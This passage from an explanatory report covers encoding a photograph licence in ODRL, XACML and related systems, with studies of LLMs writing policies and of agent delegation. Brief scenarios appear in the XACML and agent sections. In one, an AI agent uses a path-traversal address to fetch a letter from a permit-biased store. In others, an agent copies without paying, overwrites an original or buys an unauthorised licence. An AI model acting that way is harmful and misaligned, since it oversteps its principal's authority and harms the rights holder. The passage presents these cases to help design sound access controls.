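| Atoms, after cleaning | 39.62% | 84.86% |
| Rules, after cleaning | 16.85% | 38.72% |

The meeting seems to have helped a great deal with vocabulary and much less with rules. Because there were three coders and the sections differed each week, it is hard to say how much of the rise came from the discussion and how much from the change in text.

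The low figures also overstate the disagreement. "If A or B, then C" can be encoded as one rule or two, and a program reaches the same conclusions either way. Turnip accepts different encodings of the same words. For "other than a computer program", one coder wrote a single rule with a "not", while another wrote three rules, including an exception and its priority over the main rule.

Other differences were about the law. One coder put "research or study" into one atom, although an Australian court had considered research and study separately. The Act also lists matters to which regard "shall be had" in judging whether a dealing is fair, and one coder wrote these as plain statements instead of obligations. Comparing the written rules counts harmless differences and legal mistakes in the same way, and cannot detect a mistake that all three coders made.

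### Testing rules on cases

Running cases through the rules avoids this problem because it compares verdicts instead of wording. For *Explainability by design* (2025), Cristani, Governatori and colleagues trained about thirty people in defeasible deontic logic and kept the fourteen who completed a trial coding correctly. Each encoded seven Italian legal texts. They then encoded descriptions of cases whose legal consequences jurists had already worked out. A separate group ran the cases through a reasoner called Houdini.

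The error rate averaged 6%, and the coders corrected most errors almost immediately. Cristani and colleagues conclude that legal coding is reliable, but they say their procedure biased the error rate downwards. They selected the coders, and let them consult each other and correct their rules before the tests. The same people encoded both the laws and the cases, so the vocabulary in the two matched better than it would have if strangers had encoded them separately.

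One case still produced contradictory conclusions. Mario, whose brother Alberto has mistreated him for years, kills Alberto with arsenic. The article on homicide sets life imprisonment for poisoning or premeditation. One coder argued that the mistreatment amounted to provocation, which could offset the poisoning but not the premeditation. Provocation is a general mitigating circumstance that the encoded article doesn't mention, so the case exposed missing law that checking each rule against its own sentence would not have found.

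Encoding a page of 1,800 characters took roughly two hours on average and ranged from 54 minutes to almost three hours. At the average rate, a coder would finish Ana's seven items in under half an hour. Encoding the cases took about as long per character as encoding the law, which surprised the researchers.

### Language models as encoders

Attempts to automate part of this work predate large language models. Peters and Wyner (2016), in *Legal Text Interpretation*, used the text-analysis toolkit GATE to find duties and the people who bear them in legal texts. Experts corrected the results over repeated rounds. The method was meant to help scholars read the texts closely, and the scholars still interpreted them.

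Mustafa, Nadgeri and colleagues (2025), in *From Instructions to ODRL Usage Policies*, asked GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write ODRL policies for twelve cases from the cultural sector. The prompt contained the ODRL vocabulary, and later versions added explanations, examples and rules for correcting mistakes. When the prompt contained only the vocabulary, typical errors were putting the action `use` where ODRL expects the name of a measured quantity, and inventing a property called `location`.

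The best reported accuracy was 91.95%. The printed calculation is 217 out of 336, which is 65%, but 217 out of 236 gives the reported figure, so the denominator is probably a misprint. The score measures whether the file has the required parts, including a title, a creator and an issue date, so a policy with the wrong deadline can get a perfect score.

Zhong, Huang and Du (2025) scored format and meaning separately in *AgentODRL*. Their system adds two checks to a language model's first draft. A small fine-tuned model lists the parties, assets, actions and other points in the text, and the main model compares its draft with that list. A validator then reports format errors, and the main model tries again, up to eight times. The table shows results for two of the three models tested, first with only the ODRL vocabulary in the prompt and then with both checks.

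| Model and type of text | Format, vocabulary only | Format, with checks | Meaning, vocabulary only | Meaning, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, one self-contained policy | 81.52 | 99.94 | 94.49 | 98.64 |
| GPT-4.1, several separate policies | 81.13 | 99.75 | 86.47 | 97.27 |
| GPT-4.1, clauses that refer to each other | 86.18 | 99.86 | 76.18 | 96.40 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, one self-contained policy | 80.02 | 92.13 | 55.17 | 76.50 |
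| GPT-4.1-nano, several separate policies | 79.18 | 92.26 | 49.00 | 69.44 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, clauses that refer to each other | 79.98 | 91.07 | 34.87 | 61.53 |

Given only the vocabulary, GPT-4.1 got both its best format score and its worst meaning score on texts whose clauses refer to each other. Clause 5 of the photograph licence is an example, because its phrase "the same photographs" depends on clause 1. In a second experiment, GPT-4.1 first copied the content of each referenced clause into the clause that mentioned it and split the text into separate policies. This raised the meaning score of the smaller GPT-4.1-nano on these texts from 61.53 to 82.00.

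There are several reasons to treat the meaning scores with caution:

- The 770 test cases come from 70 originals, which another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, varied while keeping their logic. The 110 cases with cross-references therefore contain only ten logical structures.
- A language model wrote the checklist for each text, and two language models marked the policies against it. Nobody ran a request through a policy.
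- The system also writes its policies to a checklist of the same sort, which may inflate its scores.
- In the second experiment, two of the overall scores lie outside the range of the category scores they should average. One is 88.07, though no category exceeds 84.50.

OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4.1 with stronger models, so current systems may well do better, but the scoring problem would remain. Suppose a model encodes the payment in clause 2 with `obligation` instead of `duty`. The validator accepts both versions of the file, and an item such as "Ben pays 10 euros" is present in both. The difference appears only when someone tests a copy for which Ben has not paid, which is allowed under one file and refused under the other.

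In May 2025, Cristani and colleagues described the results of automated translation into defeasible deontic logic as "quite disappointing so far". A month later, *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) compared language models on that task.

### How a program finds a conflict

A permission and a prohibition conflict if at least one possible act falls under both. If P(*x*) means that act *x* meets the conditions of the permission and F(*x*) that it meets those of the prohibition, the program has to decide whether this formula is true:

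∃*x* (P(*x*) ∧ F(*x*))

A constraint solver such as Z3 searches for values that make both conditions true, and either returns an example or reports that none exists. A theorem prover such as Vampire starts from background facts and tries to prove the formula or its negation, usually by assuming the opposite and deriving a contradiction. Both methods cover every possible request, including those that nobody thought to test.

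Suppose Ana needs the archive for an exhibition and issues a second version of the licence, which forbids Ben to copy photographs from 1 March 2027. She forgets to withdraw the first version, so the store now holds both. If *d* is the time of copying, the rules are:

- Permission (first version): *d* < 1 April 2027
- Prohibition (second version): *d* ≥ 1 March 2027

A solver asked for a time that meets both conditions could return noon on 15 March. That proves there is a conflict but doesn't show how far it extends. *ODRL Policy Comparison Through Normalisation* (Salas, Pareti and Konstantinidis, 2026) gives a method that does. It splits each rule at every boundary date found in either rule, so that any two pieces are either identical or do not overlap. Each date here stands for midnight at the start of that day.

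```
permission:   d < 1 March
              d = 1 March
              1 March < d < 1 April

prohibition:  d = 1 March
              1 March < d < 1 April
              d = 1 April
              d > 1 April
```

The rules share two pieces, which together make up all of March. To find them, the program only has to look for identical lines. The same comparison shows whether two rules are equivalent and whether one is contained in the other, meaning that all its pieces also appear there.

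Salas and colleagues then delete the shared pieces from the permission and drop the prohibitions. This leaves Ben with permission to copy before 1 March, and a closed default refuses everything else. They prove that the new policy means the same as the old one under their semantics, in which a prohibition always overrides a permission. Under ODRL's own default, a conflict within a policy makes the whole policy void, so Ana should see the list of shared pieces before a program deletes them. The shortened policy also no longer distinguishes an express ban from a gap.

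One can also use the pieces to find gaps, although Salas and colleagues do not. One starts with a rule that covers every act of copying, splits it at the values used in the licence, and looks for pieces that neither the permission nor the prohibition covers.

| Ben wants to copy | Before 1 March 2027 | In March 2027 | From 1 April 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A photograph, for the agreed book | Permitted | Permitted and prohibited | Prohibited |
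| A photograph, for anything else | Gap | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Anything else in the store | Gap | Gap | Gap |

No rule mentions Ana's letters, but the last row includes them because the method splits assets into "the photographs" and "not the photographs". Sergot's enumeration would miss the letters unless somebody had thought of them at the start.

The method has limits that matter for this licence:

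- It treats every name as separate from every other. If Ana permitted `use` and prohibited `modify`, the program would report no overlap, although in ODRL `use` includes `modify`. Somebody would have to replace `use` with a list of narrower actions first.
- It leaves out Duties attached to permissions, so it ignores the payment in clause 2.
- It cannot split obligations. An obligation to pay at least 10 euros, split at 20, would become three obligations: one payment between 10 and 20, one of exactly 20 and one above 20.
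- It leaves out sets, so the example treats the photograph collection as a single asset.

The number of pieces can also grow quickly. In the worst case, a condition with two boundary values produces five pieces, so three such conditions give 125 and ten give nearly 10 million. Salas and colleagues provide a prototype but no measurements of its speed.

### Conflicts that depend on background knowledge

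A program can compare dates without extra data, but it can't do the same with places. If the first version of the licence permits copying in Europe and the second prohibits it in Germany, a program treats the two place names as unrelated unless it has data showing that Germany is in Europe.

Mustafa, Collarana and colleagues (2026), in *Denotational Semantics for ODRL*, supply the missing facts as a knowledge base, a list of concepts with their relations, such as "Germany is part of Europe". Each condition then stands for the set of concepts that satisfy it. "Part of Europe" covers Germany, France and so on, while "part of Germany" covers Germany and any region of it on the list. The program intersects the sets and returns one of three verdicts:

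- **Conflict**: the intersection is empty, so nothing can satisfy both conditions.
- **Compatible**: at least one concept satisfies both.
- **Unknown**: the knowledge base lacks a term that the program needs.

The names "Compatible" and "Conflict" are misleading when one rule is a permission and the other a prohibition. Europe and Germany are Compatible, so the two versions of the licence contradict each other about copies made in Germany. A verdict of Conflict would mean that the two rules never apply to the same act. The names make more sense for conditions within a single rule. For example, a permission that requires a purpose to be both commercial and academic can never apply, probably because somebody wrote "and" instead of "or".

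In one scenario, the Bavarian State Library lets non-commercial users within Europe see its German-language manuscripts. An archive in France then asks for access in French and gives scientific research as its purpose. The verdict is Compatible on location but Conflict on language, which blocks the request. The verdict on purpose is Unknown, because the vocabulary classes scientific research under research and development without specifying whether that is commercial.

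Mustafa and colleagues wrote 154 test problems in one format for Vampire and another for Z3, and the two programs agreed on every verdict. This is good evidence against a fault in either program or in one of the translations. It is weaker evidence about real policies, because the team built the problems itself and the largest knowledge base has only ten concepts. The framework also compares only conditions, not whole rules, and it does not cover conditions on dates.

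The tests did show how much a verdict can depend on negative facts. ODRL lets a drafter require exactly one of two conditions, such as commercial or non-commercial use. For non-commercial research, the knowledge base contained a statement ruling out commercial use, and the verdict was Compatible. For commercial research, it contained no statement ruling out non-commercial use, so the verdict was Unknown.

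Unknown is a safe verdict while Ana is still drafting, because she can look into it, but it is less safe once the store decides live requests. Suppose she permits copying only in Bavaria, and the store's knowledge base lists only countries. Under the printed definition, a condition with an unknown term accepts any place in the knowledge base, so a request from France would meet the condition. Mustafa and colleagues say their approach denies live requests by default, but that holds only when the unknown term is in the request. Ana should not publish a policy until every term in it is in the knowledge base.

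### A checking procedure

Four steps would catch most of these errors in a short licence.

The first step is to write test requests with known answers. Ana and Ben should agree on those answers in plain language before they see any code, so neither needs to know the notation. The tests follow the readings chosen earlier, and each catches an error that at least one encoding or reading in the earlier sections is prone to.

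| Test | Right answer | Error it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Ben has paid and asks for his first copy | Permit | Treating the duty to delete as already broken |
| Ben asks for a second copy without paying again | Refuse | Letting one payment cover every copy |
| Ben has paid and asks for a copy on the afternoon of 31 March 2027 | Permit | Ending the licence at the start of its last day |
| A working copy made on 1 October 2026 still exists on 1 November | Breach | Using one fixed deadline for all copies |
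| Ana corrects the colours of an original herself | No breach | Applying clause 4 to everyone |
| Ben has authorised Falk, then authorises Roth, and Roth asks to copy | Refuse | Treating the second authorisation as effective |
| Ben has paid and asks for a copy three days after Ana's notice | Permit | Ending the licence as soon as she gives notice |

**2. A second person should encode the licence independently.** This catches ambiguities that the first encoder resolved without noticing. Both encoders should use the same list of basic terms, which made the Australian encodings easier to compare. But the terms must not settle the disputed readings. For example, an atom called `paidForThisCopy` would build in the reading that each copy needs its own payment. A language model could be the second encoder if it works from the licence and has not seen the first encoding.

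The comparison should be between the encodings' verdicts, not their wording. For the permissions and prohibitions, the normalisation method can list the pieces that appear in only one encoding. Each piece describes a group of requests on which the two encodings might disagree, and Ana and Ben can turn it into a new test.

**3. Conflict check.** A conflict check finds permissions that overlap with prohibitions, such as those for March 2027, and conditions that nothing can satisfy. It should cover every version of the licence still in the store and any general terms that apply alongside it. Before the check, someone has to expand broad actions such as `use` and add the background facts about places and purposes. Afterwards, a person should settle each Unknown result.

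**4. Gap check.** This step catches omissions. Test requests tend to miss them because whoever forgot a subject in the licence will probably forget it in the tests too. For each gap, Ana decides whether to add a permission, add a prohibition or rely on the default rule. The check covers only the kinds of act given to the program, so she should repeat it for deleting, sharing and any other operation the store offers.

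## Deciding requests at run time with XACML

Once Ana and Ben trust their encoding, the store needs a program that applies it each time the agent asks for a file. XACML specifies both an XML language for access policies and the parts of the system that use them. Version 3.0 became an OASIS Standard on 22 January 2013, and *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017) is the corrected text.

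### The path of one request

The standard divides the work among four "points":

- At the policy administration point, Ana writes her policies.
- The policy enforcement point is the part of the store that can release or withhold a file.
- The policy decision point is the program that evaluates the policies.
- A policy information point supplies facts, such as the store's record of payments.

A fifth part, the context handler, translates messages between the others. Suppose that on 1 December 2026 the agent asks to copy photograph 7.

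1. Ana has already made her policies available to the decision point.
2. The agent sends its request to the enforcement point, which forwards it to the context handler.
3. The context handler rewrites the request as a list of attributes and sends the list to the decision point.
4. The policy depends on whether Ben has paid, which is not in the request. The context handler fetches this fact from the payment record.
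5. The decision point evaluates the policy and returns Permit.
6. The enforcement point carries out any instructions that came with the decision, then releases the copy.

By step 5 the list of attributes looks like this:

| Category | Attributes |
|---|---|
| Access subject | Ben |
| Intermediary subject | The agent |
| Resource | Photograph 7, in the collection "photographs" |
| Action | Copy, for the agreed book |
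| Environment | 1 December 2026, 10:00 UTC |
| Payments (a category the store defines) | One unused payment of 10 euros |

XACML defines the access subject as the entity that initiated the request and an intermediary subject as one through which the request passed. If Ben asked for photograph 7, he is the access subject and the agent is an intermediary. If the agent chose the picture itself, it is less clear who initiated the request. Ana does not appear in the list, and no standard category covers the person to whom a requester owes a duty.

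### Rules, policies and the four decisions

An XACML rule has an effect, either Permit or Deny. Its target describes the requests it is for, and an optional condition narrows it further. A policy groups rules, and a policy set groups policies or other policy sets. Each group has a combining algorithm, which turns the results of its members into one. OASIS's simplest example, a policy with a single rule, takes 39 lines of XML, so this sketch of clauses 1, 2 and 4 uses a shorter notation:

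```
policy "licence"
  target:      collection = photographs
  combining:   deny-overrides

  rule "copy"      effect: Permit
    target:        subject = Ben, action = copy
    condition:     purpose = agreed-book
                   and time < 2027-04-01T00:00Z
                   and unused-payments >= 1
    on Permit:     mark-one-payment-used

  rule "alter"     effect: Deny
    target:        subject = Ben, action = alter
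```

A request can have four outcomes.

| The agent asks to | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Copy photograph 7, with a payment available | Permit | The target and condition of "copy" both hold |
| Alter photograph 7 | Deny | The target of "alter" matches |
| Copy one of Ana's letters | NotApplicable | The letter is outside the policy's target |
| Copy photograph 7 while the payment record is offline | Indeterminate | The decision point cannot evaluate the condition |

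XACML returns NotApplicable when no rule applies to a request and Deny when a rule prohibits it. Verdicts under ODRL's 2018 standard cannot make this distinction. If the agent asks for photograph 7 and Ben has not paid, the Permit rule's condition is false, so the rule returns NotApplicable. The log would then show the same result for an unpaid photograph as for a letter. On the reading chosen earlier, copying without payment is a breach, so Ana needs to write a separate Deny rule for it.

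The outage can also be mistaken for an unpaid bill. If Ana tests for payment in the rule's target, XACML by default treats a missing value as no match, just as it would an unpaid bill. She can prevent this by marking the attribute as one that must be present, so that a missing value gives Indeterminate.

### When two rules apply

The second version of the licence forbids Ben to copy from 1 March 2027. Suppose Ana adds this prohibition to the policy as a Deny rule without removing the old Permit rule. The table gives each algorithm's result for three requests to copy photograph 7.

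| Combining algorithm | 15 March, paid | 15 March, payment record offline | 15 February, for a second book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny-overrides | Deny | Deny | NotApplicable |
| Permit-overrides | Permit | Indeterminate | NotApplicable |
| First-applicable, Permit rule listed first | Permit | Indeterminate | NotApplicable |
| First-applicable, Deny rule listed first | Deny | Deny | NotApplicable |
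| Deny-unless-permit | Permit | Deny | Deny |
| Permit-unless-deny | Deny | Deny | Permit |

In the first column, both rules apply. Deny-overrides returns Deny if any rule does, and permit-overrides returns Permit if any rule does. First-applicable returns the result of the first rule that applies, so moving a rule up the file can change Ben's licence.

The second column shows how an error affects the decision. With the payment record offline, the decision point cannot determine whether the old rule would return Permit. Under deny-overrides this makes no difference because the new rule already denies the request. Under permit-overrides a Permit from the old rule would override that denial, so the decision point returns Indeterminate. To work this out, it tracks whether each failed rule could have led to a Permit, a Deny or either, but it reports only Indeterminate.

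The name deny-unless-permit is misleading because, although the algorithm denies any request that no rule covers, a single Permit overrides any number of Denies. If Ana wants prohibitions to override permissions and uncovered requests to be denied, she needs to use deny-overrides inside the policy and place that policy in a policy set that uses deny-unless-permit.

Another algorithm, only-one-applicable, works only on policies and returns Indeterminate when more than one has a matching target. It resembles ODRL's `invalid` setting, but affects only the request at hand. It checks targets but not conditions. If Ana stored the two versions as separate policies, both with the target "photographs", every request for a photograph would fail, even in February, when the versions agree.

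Ana can rank one particular rule above another, as LegalRuleML's override does, by listing it first under the first-applicable algorithm or by putting the two rules in a small policy with its own combining algorithm.

### A request for Ana's letters

The agent now asks to copy a letter. The policy returns NotApplicable whichever algorithm it uses, because its target does not match the request and the algorithm never runs. Whether the agent can copy the letter then depends on the type of enforcement point, and the standard describes three. The table assumes that no instructions accompany the decision.

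| Decision | Base | Deny-biased | Permit-biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit | Release | Release | Release |
| Deny | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| NotApplicable, as for a letter | Undefined | Refuse | Release |
| Indeterminate, as in an outage | Undefined | Refuse | Release |

Whoever builds the enforcement point chooses its bias, which is the default rule for gaps, closed or open. Two stores could load Ana's policy and reach the same decision about the letter, yet one could release it while the other refuses. A permit-biased store would also release photographs whenever the payment record failed, as long as no Deny rule applied.

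OASIS strongly advises against treating NotApplicable as Permit in an open system, and the reason applies to Ana even if she adds a Deny rule for her letters. Suppose the rule matches addresses beginning with `/letters/`. Web servers often accept several spellings of one address, so the agent could request `/photographs/../letters/12` and get the same file. Unless the matching function recognises the second spelling, the rule does not apply, and a permit-biased store releases the letter. The same passage ends with a note that an enforcement point must refuse access without an explicit Permit, but the note cites the binding section on permit-biased points, which it contradicts.

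Ana can remove the dependence on the enforcement point's bias by using the outer policy set described above with an empty target, so that it covers the whole store. The decision point then returns Deny for the letter, but the final decision no longer distinguishes a gap from a prohibition or an outage. A deny-biased enforcement point keeps the letter just as safe and preserves that distinction in the log, so it is the better choice if Ana can rely on whoever builds the store.

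### An XACML obligation is an instruction to the store

In XACML, an "obligation" is an operation that the enforcement point should perform when it enforces a decision, such as `mark-one-payment-used` in the sketch. It is different from both Hohfeld's duty and an ODRL Duty. Version 3.0 defines no standard obligations, so the people who write the policies and those who build the enforcement point have to agree on what each one means. If an enforcement point receives a Permit with an obligation it cannot interpret or carry out, it must not release the file.

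For payment this works better than ODRL in one respect. Each copy uses up a payment, so twelve copies cost 120 euros. The mechanism has two weaknesses, though:

- If the agent sends twelve requests at the same moment, the decision point may evaluate all of them before the enforcement point has marked the single payment as used. The store has to lock the payment record to prevent this.
- Suppose a second Permit rule lets Ben copy press pictures free of charge, and photograph 7 is a press picture. Under permit-overrides the decision point may evaluate the rules in any order and stops at the first Permit. Ben's payment disappears on some occasions and not on others. The "ordered" version of the algorithm fixes the sequence.

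XACML cannot represent the other reading of clause 2, in which Ben may copy first and then owes 10 euros. An XACML obligation could require the store to write "Ben owes 10 euros" in a ledger, but XACML does not make that entry a duty of Ben's or a claim of Ana's, or register a breach if he never pays.

Deletion loses more, because an obligation to delete the working copy after 30 days binds the store, and the copy may disappear without Ben doing anything.

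| | Clause 3 | An XACML obligation to delete |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to act | Ben | The enforcement point |
| To whom | Ana | Nobody |
| If the copy is on Ben's own computer | Ben must still delete it | The store cannot delete it, so it must refuse the copy at the outset |
| If the copy still exists on day 31 | Ben has wronged Ana | XACML has no term for this |

Ana could weaken the instruction to "remind Ben on day 25". The reminder could also be written as XACML "advice", which the enforcement point may ignore. In either form, the policy doesn't include the duty itself, which remains in the licence text.

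An obligation on a Deny can lead an enforcement point to grant access. Suppose Ana attaches "email Ana" to the rule against altering originals. Under the standard's binding text, a permit-biased enforcement point refuses access on a Deny only if it can carry out the obligation, and grants access in all other cases. Read literally, this would let the agent alter the photograph if the store's mail server were broken. An introductory section of the standard, however, has enforcement points refuse access when they cannot carry out an obligation.

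### Tracing a delegated policy back to its source

OASIS's *XACML v3.0 Administration and Delegation Profile Version 1.0* (2014) extends the core language with rules about who may issue policies. A policy can name its issuer, and the decision point trusts any policy that does not. Access policies govern requests for files, while administrative policies specify who may issue policies about which requests.

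Clause 5 allows Ben to authorise a printing firm, so the store might hold these policies:

| Policy | Issuer | Content |
|---|---|---|
| A | None | Ben may issue policies about a printing firm copying the photographs for the book |
| B | Ben | Falk may copy anything in the store |
| C | Mallory, a stranger | Falk may copy anything in the store |

Falk asks to copy photograph 7. The decision point then does what the profile calls reduction:

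1. It evaluates the request against all the policies. B and C return Permit. A does not apply, because it concerns the issuing of policies.
2. It turns policy B into a new question: may Ben issue a policy that permits Falk to copy photograph 7?
3. Policy A returns Permit for that question. A names no issuer, so the trail has reached a trusted policy, and B's Permit counts.
4. It asks the same question about Mallory and finds no policy that authorises her. It discards C as if C did not exist.
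5. It combines what is left, and the result is Permit.

The chain of authorisation can be longer. In OASIS's example, Bob lets Alice use a printer, Carol has authorised Bob to give that permission, and a trusted policy authorises Carol.

The decision point repeats the check for each request, so a policy can be valid for one request but not the next. If Falk asks for a letter, policy B matches again, but policy A does not authorize Ben to issue policies about letters. The decision point discards B and returns NotApplicable.

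In Hohfeld's terms, policy A gives Ben a power, while Mallory has a disability, so her policy has no effect. Issuing it is not a breach. The same was true of Ben's letter to Roth. The profile cannot express the opposite case, where an act takes effect although the person had no liberty to do it.

Three details of clause 5 need care:

- *One firm only.* Policy A as written would also authorise a policy for Roth. A needs a further condition that the firm is the first one the store recorded.
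- *No further delegation.* Ana can set the attribute `MaxDelegationDepth` on policy A to 1. A trail from B to A then passes, and a trail from a policy issued by Falk, through Ben, to A fails. OASIS admits that nobody can enforce this strictly, since Falk could simply make copies for someone else.
- *Granting, not blocking.* Unless policy A is limited to Permit decisions, it also authorises Ben to issue a Deny. Under deny-overrides he could then shut out a printing firm that Ana had authorised herself.

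The profile handles Clause 6 less well because it deliberately leaves revocation open. It suggests three optional models: the issuer removes the policy, a super administrator removes any policy at will, or policies themselves control who may remove a policy. The second would let the store end Ben's licence immediately. The third could protect his immunity with a rule that denies Ana's request to remove his policies until seven days after her notice. The store would have to record the date of the notice and supply it as an attribute.

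The licence does not settle whether Ana's notice also ends Falk's liberty, but the profile affects the answer. Suppose policy A authorises "anyone who is a licensee" rather than Ben by name. A decision point can look up an issuer's attributes in one of two modes. In current mode, it uses Ben's status on the day of Falk's request, so once the licence ends, it discards Ben's policy and Falk must stop. In historic mode, it uses Ben's status on the day he issued the policy, so Falk may carry on. A decision point must use one mode throughout, so this technical setting would determine the answer for every licence in the store.

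Unlike the core language, the profile never became an OASIS Standard. An earlier version was a Committee Specification, one stage below that. The November 2014 revision is a committee draft, which OASIS opened for a 30-day public review that ended on 11 February 2015.

### What a Permit is in Hohfeld's terms

In the core standard, OASIS uses "rule" instead of "privilege", "permission" and "right". This is sensible because a Permit is an instruction to the enforcement point to allow one act, not one of Hohfeld's positions.

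Ben's liberty to copy photograph 7 comes from the licence and existed before the agent made its request. The Permit means that the encoded conditions hold at that moment. If a coding error produced a Permit for altering an original, Ben would still have his duty under clause 4 and the alteration would normally be a breach, although he might argue that Ana's store had consented on her behalf. Ben also has no claim to a Permit, so if the store wrongly refuses a copy, Ana has broken none of the seven terms.

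A Deny is equally limited. The agent breaks no rule by asking for a letter and being refused. If it then finds the letter in an unprotected backup, the law and the licence, not the Deny, determine whether copying it wrongs Ana.

A Permit makes the agent able to obtain the file, since a properly built store does not release it without one. The Permit does not confer a legal power. When Falk gets a Permit, Ben's earlier act had already changed Falk's legal position, and the decision point only checked that the act was valid.

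### XACML beside Cedar, Rego and AuthZEN in 2026

XACML 3.0 remains the latest finished version. The ITU-T (2013), the telecommunications standards body of the United Nations, publishes a technically equivalent text as Recommendation X.1144. OASIS has a draft of version 4.0, which still contains template instructions such as "Remove this note before submitting for publication".

Two newer languages cover the same ground with less XML. Cedar is an open-source language from Amazon Web Services, and Rego is the language of Open Policy Agent, a general-purpose decision engine. They treat the choices in this section very differently:

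| | XACML 3.0 | Cedar | Rego |
|---|---|---|---|
| A permission and a prohibition both apply | The drafter picks an algorithm | The prohibition always wins | The drafter writes the logic |
| No rule applies | NotApplicable, unless an algorithm fills the gap | Refused | Undefined, unless the drafter sets a default |
| Instructions to the enforcement point | Obligations and advice | None in the decision | Whatever data the drafter returns |

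Cedar's fixed decision rules suit Ana's licence. Cedar would refuse the copy in March and the letter in any month, and a drafter could not change those results by choosing the wrong combining algorithm. The store's own code would have to mark each payment as used.

An enforcement point written for one engine does not work with another. For example, one built for Open Policy Agent cannot query an XACML decision point, according to *OpenID Authorization Exchange (AuthZEN)*, a guide by the vendor Curity. The OpenID Foundation, which publishes identity standards, set up its AuthZEN group to solve this. *Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026) defines a common interface through which any enforcement point can query any decision point. Foundation members approved it in January 2026 by 81 votes to 1, with 25 abstentions (OpenID Foundation, *Authorization API 1.0 Final Specification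 Approved*, 2026).

AuthZEN keeps XACML's architecture but does not specify a policy language. The *Dutch government profile for OpenID AuthZEN Authorization API*, from the agency Logius, cites XACML as a source for its definitions of enforcement and decision points, and excludes policy languages from its scope. An engine that runs XACML, Cedar or Rego could therefore answer AuthZEN queries.

The interface in a draft from the OpenID Foundation (2024) returns only true or false for a successful evaluation, with an optional "context" that can give reasons. An XACML engine behind it would have to convert the NotApplicable for Ana's letter into true or false, so the decision point, rather than the enforcement point, would choose between an open and a closed default. The log would keep the difference between a gap and a prohibition only if the engine put it in the context.

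For AI agents, the relevant work is still in draft. Many agents use other systems through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in which a program offers "tools" that the agent can call with parameters. The OpenID Foundation's *AuthZEN Working Group* page lists three drafts that would affect Ana's store:

- The COAZ-MCP Binding turns an MCP message into an AuthZEN query. A gateway in front of the store could then check a call such as "copy photograph, number 7, for the book" down to the number and the purpose.
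- The Profile for Obligations lets the two sides establish which obligation types they both support, and defines some standard ones. XACML left both to private agreement. The obligations still bind the enforcement point and not Ben.
- The Access Request and Approval Profile covers a refusal that somebody could lift. If the agent asks for a letter, the store could refuse, pass the request to Ana, and evaluate it again after she approves. Until then the refusal stands.

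The third draft would give Ana a practical way to handle a gap in the licence, because the agent's request would prompt her to make the missing decision. In Hohfeld's terms, by approving the request she would exercise a power she has as owner.

The binding sorts each call into a subject, an action, a resource and a context. XACML has separate categories for Ben, who holds the liberty, and for the agent that passes on his request. The binding has only one subject, so the mapping has to name either Ben or the agent as the subject and put the other among the subject's properties or in the context. If two stores chose differently, a rule that tests for "subject = Ben" would permit the copy in one store and never match in the other.

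## Naming the agent, its principal and its authority

An AuthZEN query can name either Ben or his agent as the subject, but only Ben can owe Ana money. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI systems cannot currently hold legal rights or duties. Unless a legislature changes this, both parties to every legal position in the photograph licence must be people or organisations.

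ODRL does not require a drafter to specify whether a party is a human or software. In a draft of the standard, W3C (2017) gave "an agent" as an example of a party without saying whether the agent was human, and the 2018 version kept the example. A file that names software as the party owing 120 euros is therefore valid ODRL.

### Three ways to name Ben's agent

Suppose the agent copies twelve photographs without paying and, while cropping one, overwrites the original. On the reading of clause 2 chosen earlier, the copies are a breach and Ana can also ask for 120 euros. Her records will depend on how she named the agent.

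| | Agent as assignee | Ben as assignee | Ben as assignee, plus a mandate for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owes the 120 euros, going by the file | The agent | Ben | Ben |
| Who answers for the altered original, going by the file | The agent | Ben | Ben |
| Who did it, going by the store's log | The agent | Ben | The agent, for Ben |

If the policy names the agent as assignee, the agent's requests match the policy without any translation between names. But the payment Duty and the ban on altering then also fall on the agent, and Ana cannot sue software. To hold Ben responsible, she would have to prove, from evidence outside the file, that the agent acted for him. Naming Ben in the payment Duty and the agent in the Permission would solve the payment problem. Naming Ben in clause 4, the ban on altering, would not work, because a Prohibition addressed to him would not match an alteration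 logged under the agent's identifier.

If Ben is the assignee, the agent is his tool, like a scanner he has switched on. He owes the money and is responsible for the original. But the store has to log everything under his name, so its records cannot show whether Ben, his agent or a thief with his password altered the picture.

With a **separate mandate**, the licence names Ben, and a second document signed by Ben identifies the agent and what it may do for him. Ben is still responsible for the original, even if the mandate covers only copying, because his duty to Ana comes from the licence and he cannot reduce it by giving his agent narrower instructions.

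A court would probably hold Ben responsible for his agent however Ana wrote the file. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, recount that Air Canada argued it was not liable for information from its chatbot, but the judge treated the chatbot as part of the airline's own digital infrastructure. If the claimant had no contract with Ben, the dispute would more often be about whether he took enough care. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, argue that he could not defend himself by saying that his agent was unpredictable, because published incidents have made that kind of harm foreseeable. They leave open whether the law should make deployers liable without fault.

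The mandate makes more difference when the agent exercises a power. Suppose the agent also signs Ben up for a second licence at 500 euros, though he authorised only the first. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a principal can be responsible for an act that a reasonable outsider would think he had authorised. Ana's store could rely on that doctrine if it saw only Ben's login, but could hardly do so after reading a mandate that excludes the purchase.

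### Delegation credentials

On the web, people often use OAuth to let one program use another service. The person approves the access, and the program receives a token, a string of characters that it sends with its requests. According to *AI Identity* (2026), AI agents break two assumptions in OAuth 2.0: that a human is present to consent, and that delegation takes a single step, from one program to one service. Using OAuth unmodified for agents leads either to broad permanent keys or to an agent that replays the user's token. Replaying the token is equivalent to encoding Ben as the assignee and leaves the same gap in the log. Chains of delegations also have no standard format.

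South and colleagues extend OAuth and OpenID Connect, a login standard built on it, so that the agent has an identity of its own:

1. Ben logs in to an identity provider, which issues a token that identifies him.
2. He registers the agent there, and a second token identifies the agent and can list its limitations.
3. He signs a delegation token that refers to both, with limits and an expiry date.
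4. The agent presents the tokens to Ana's store, which checks the signature, the references and the limits before it grants access.

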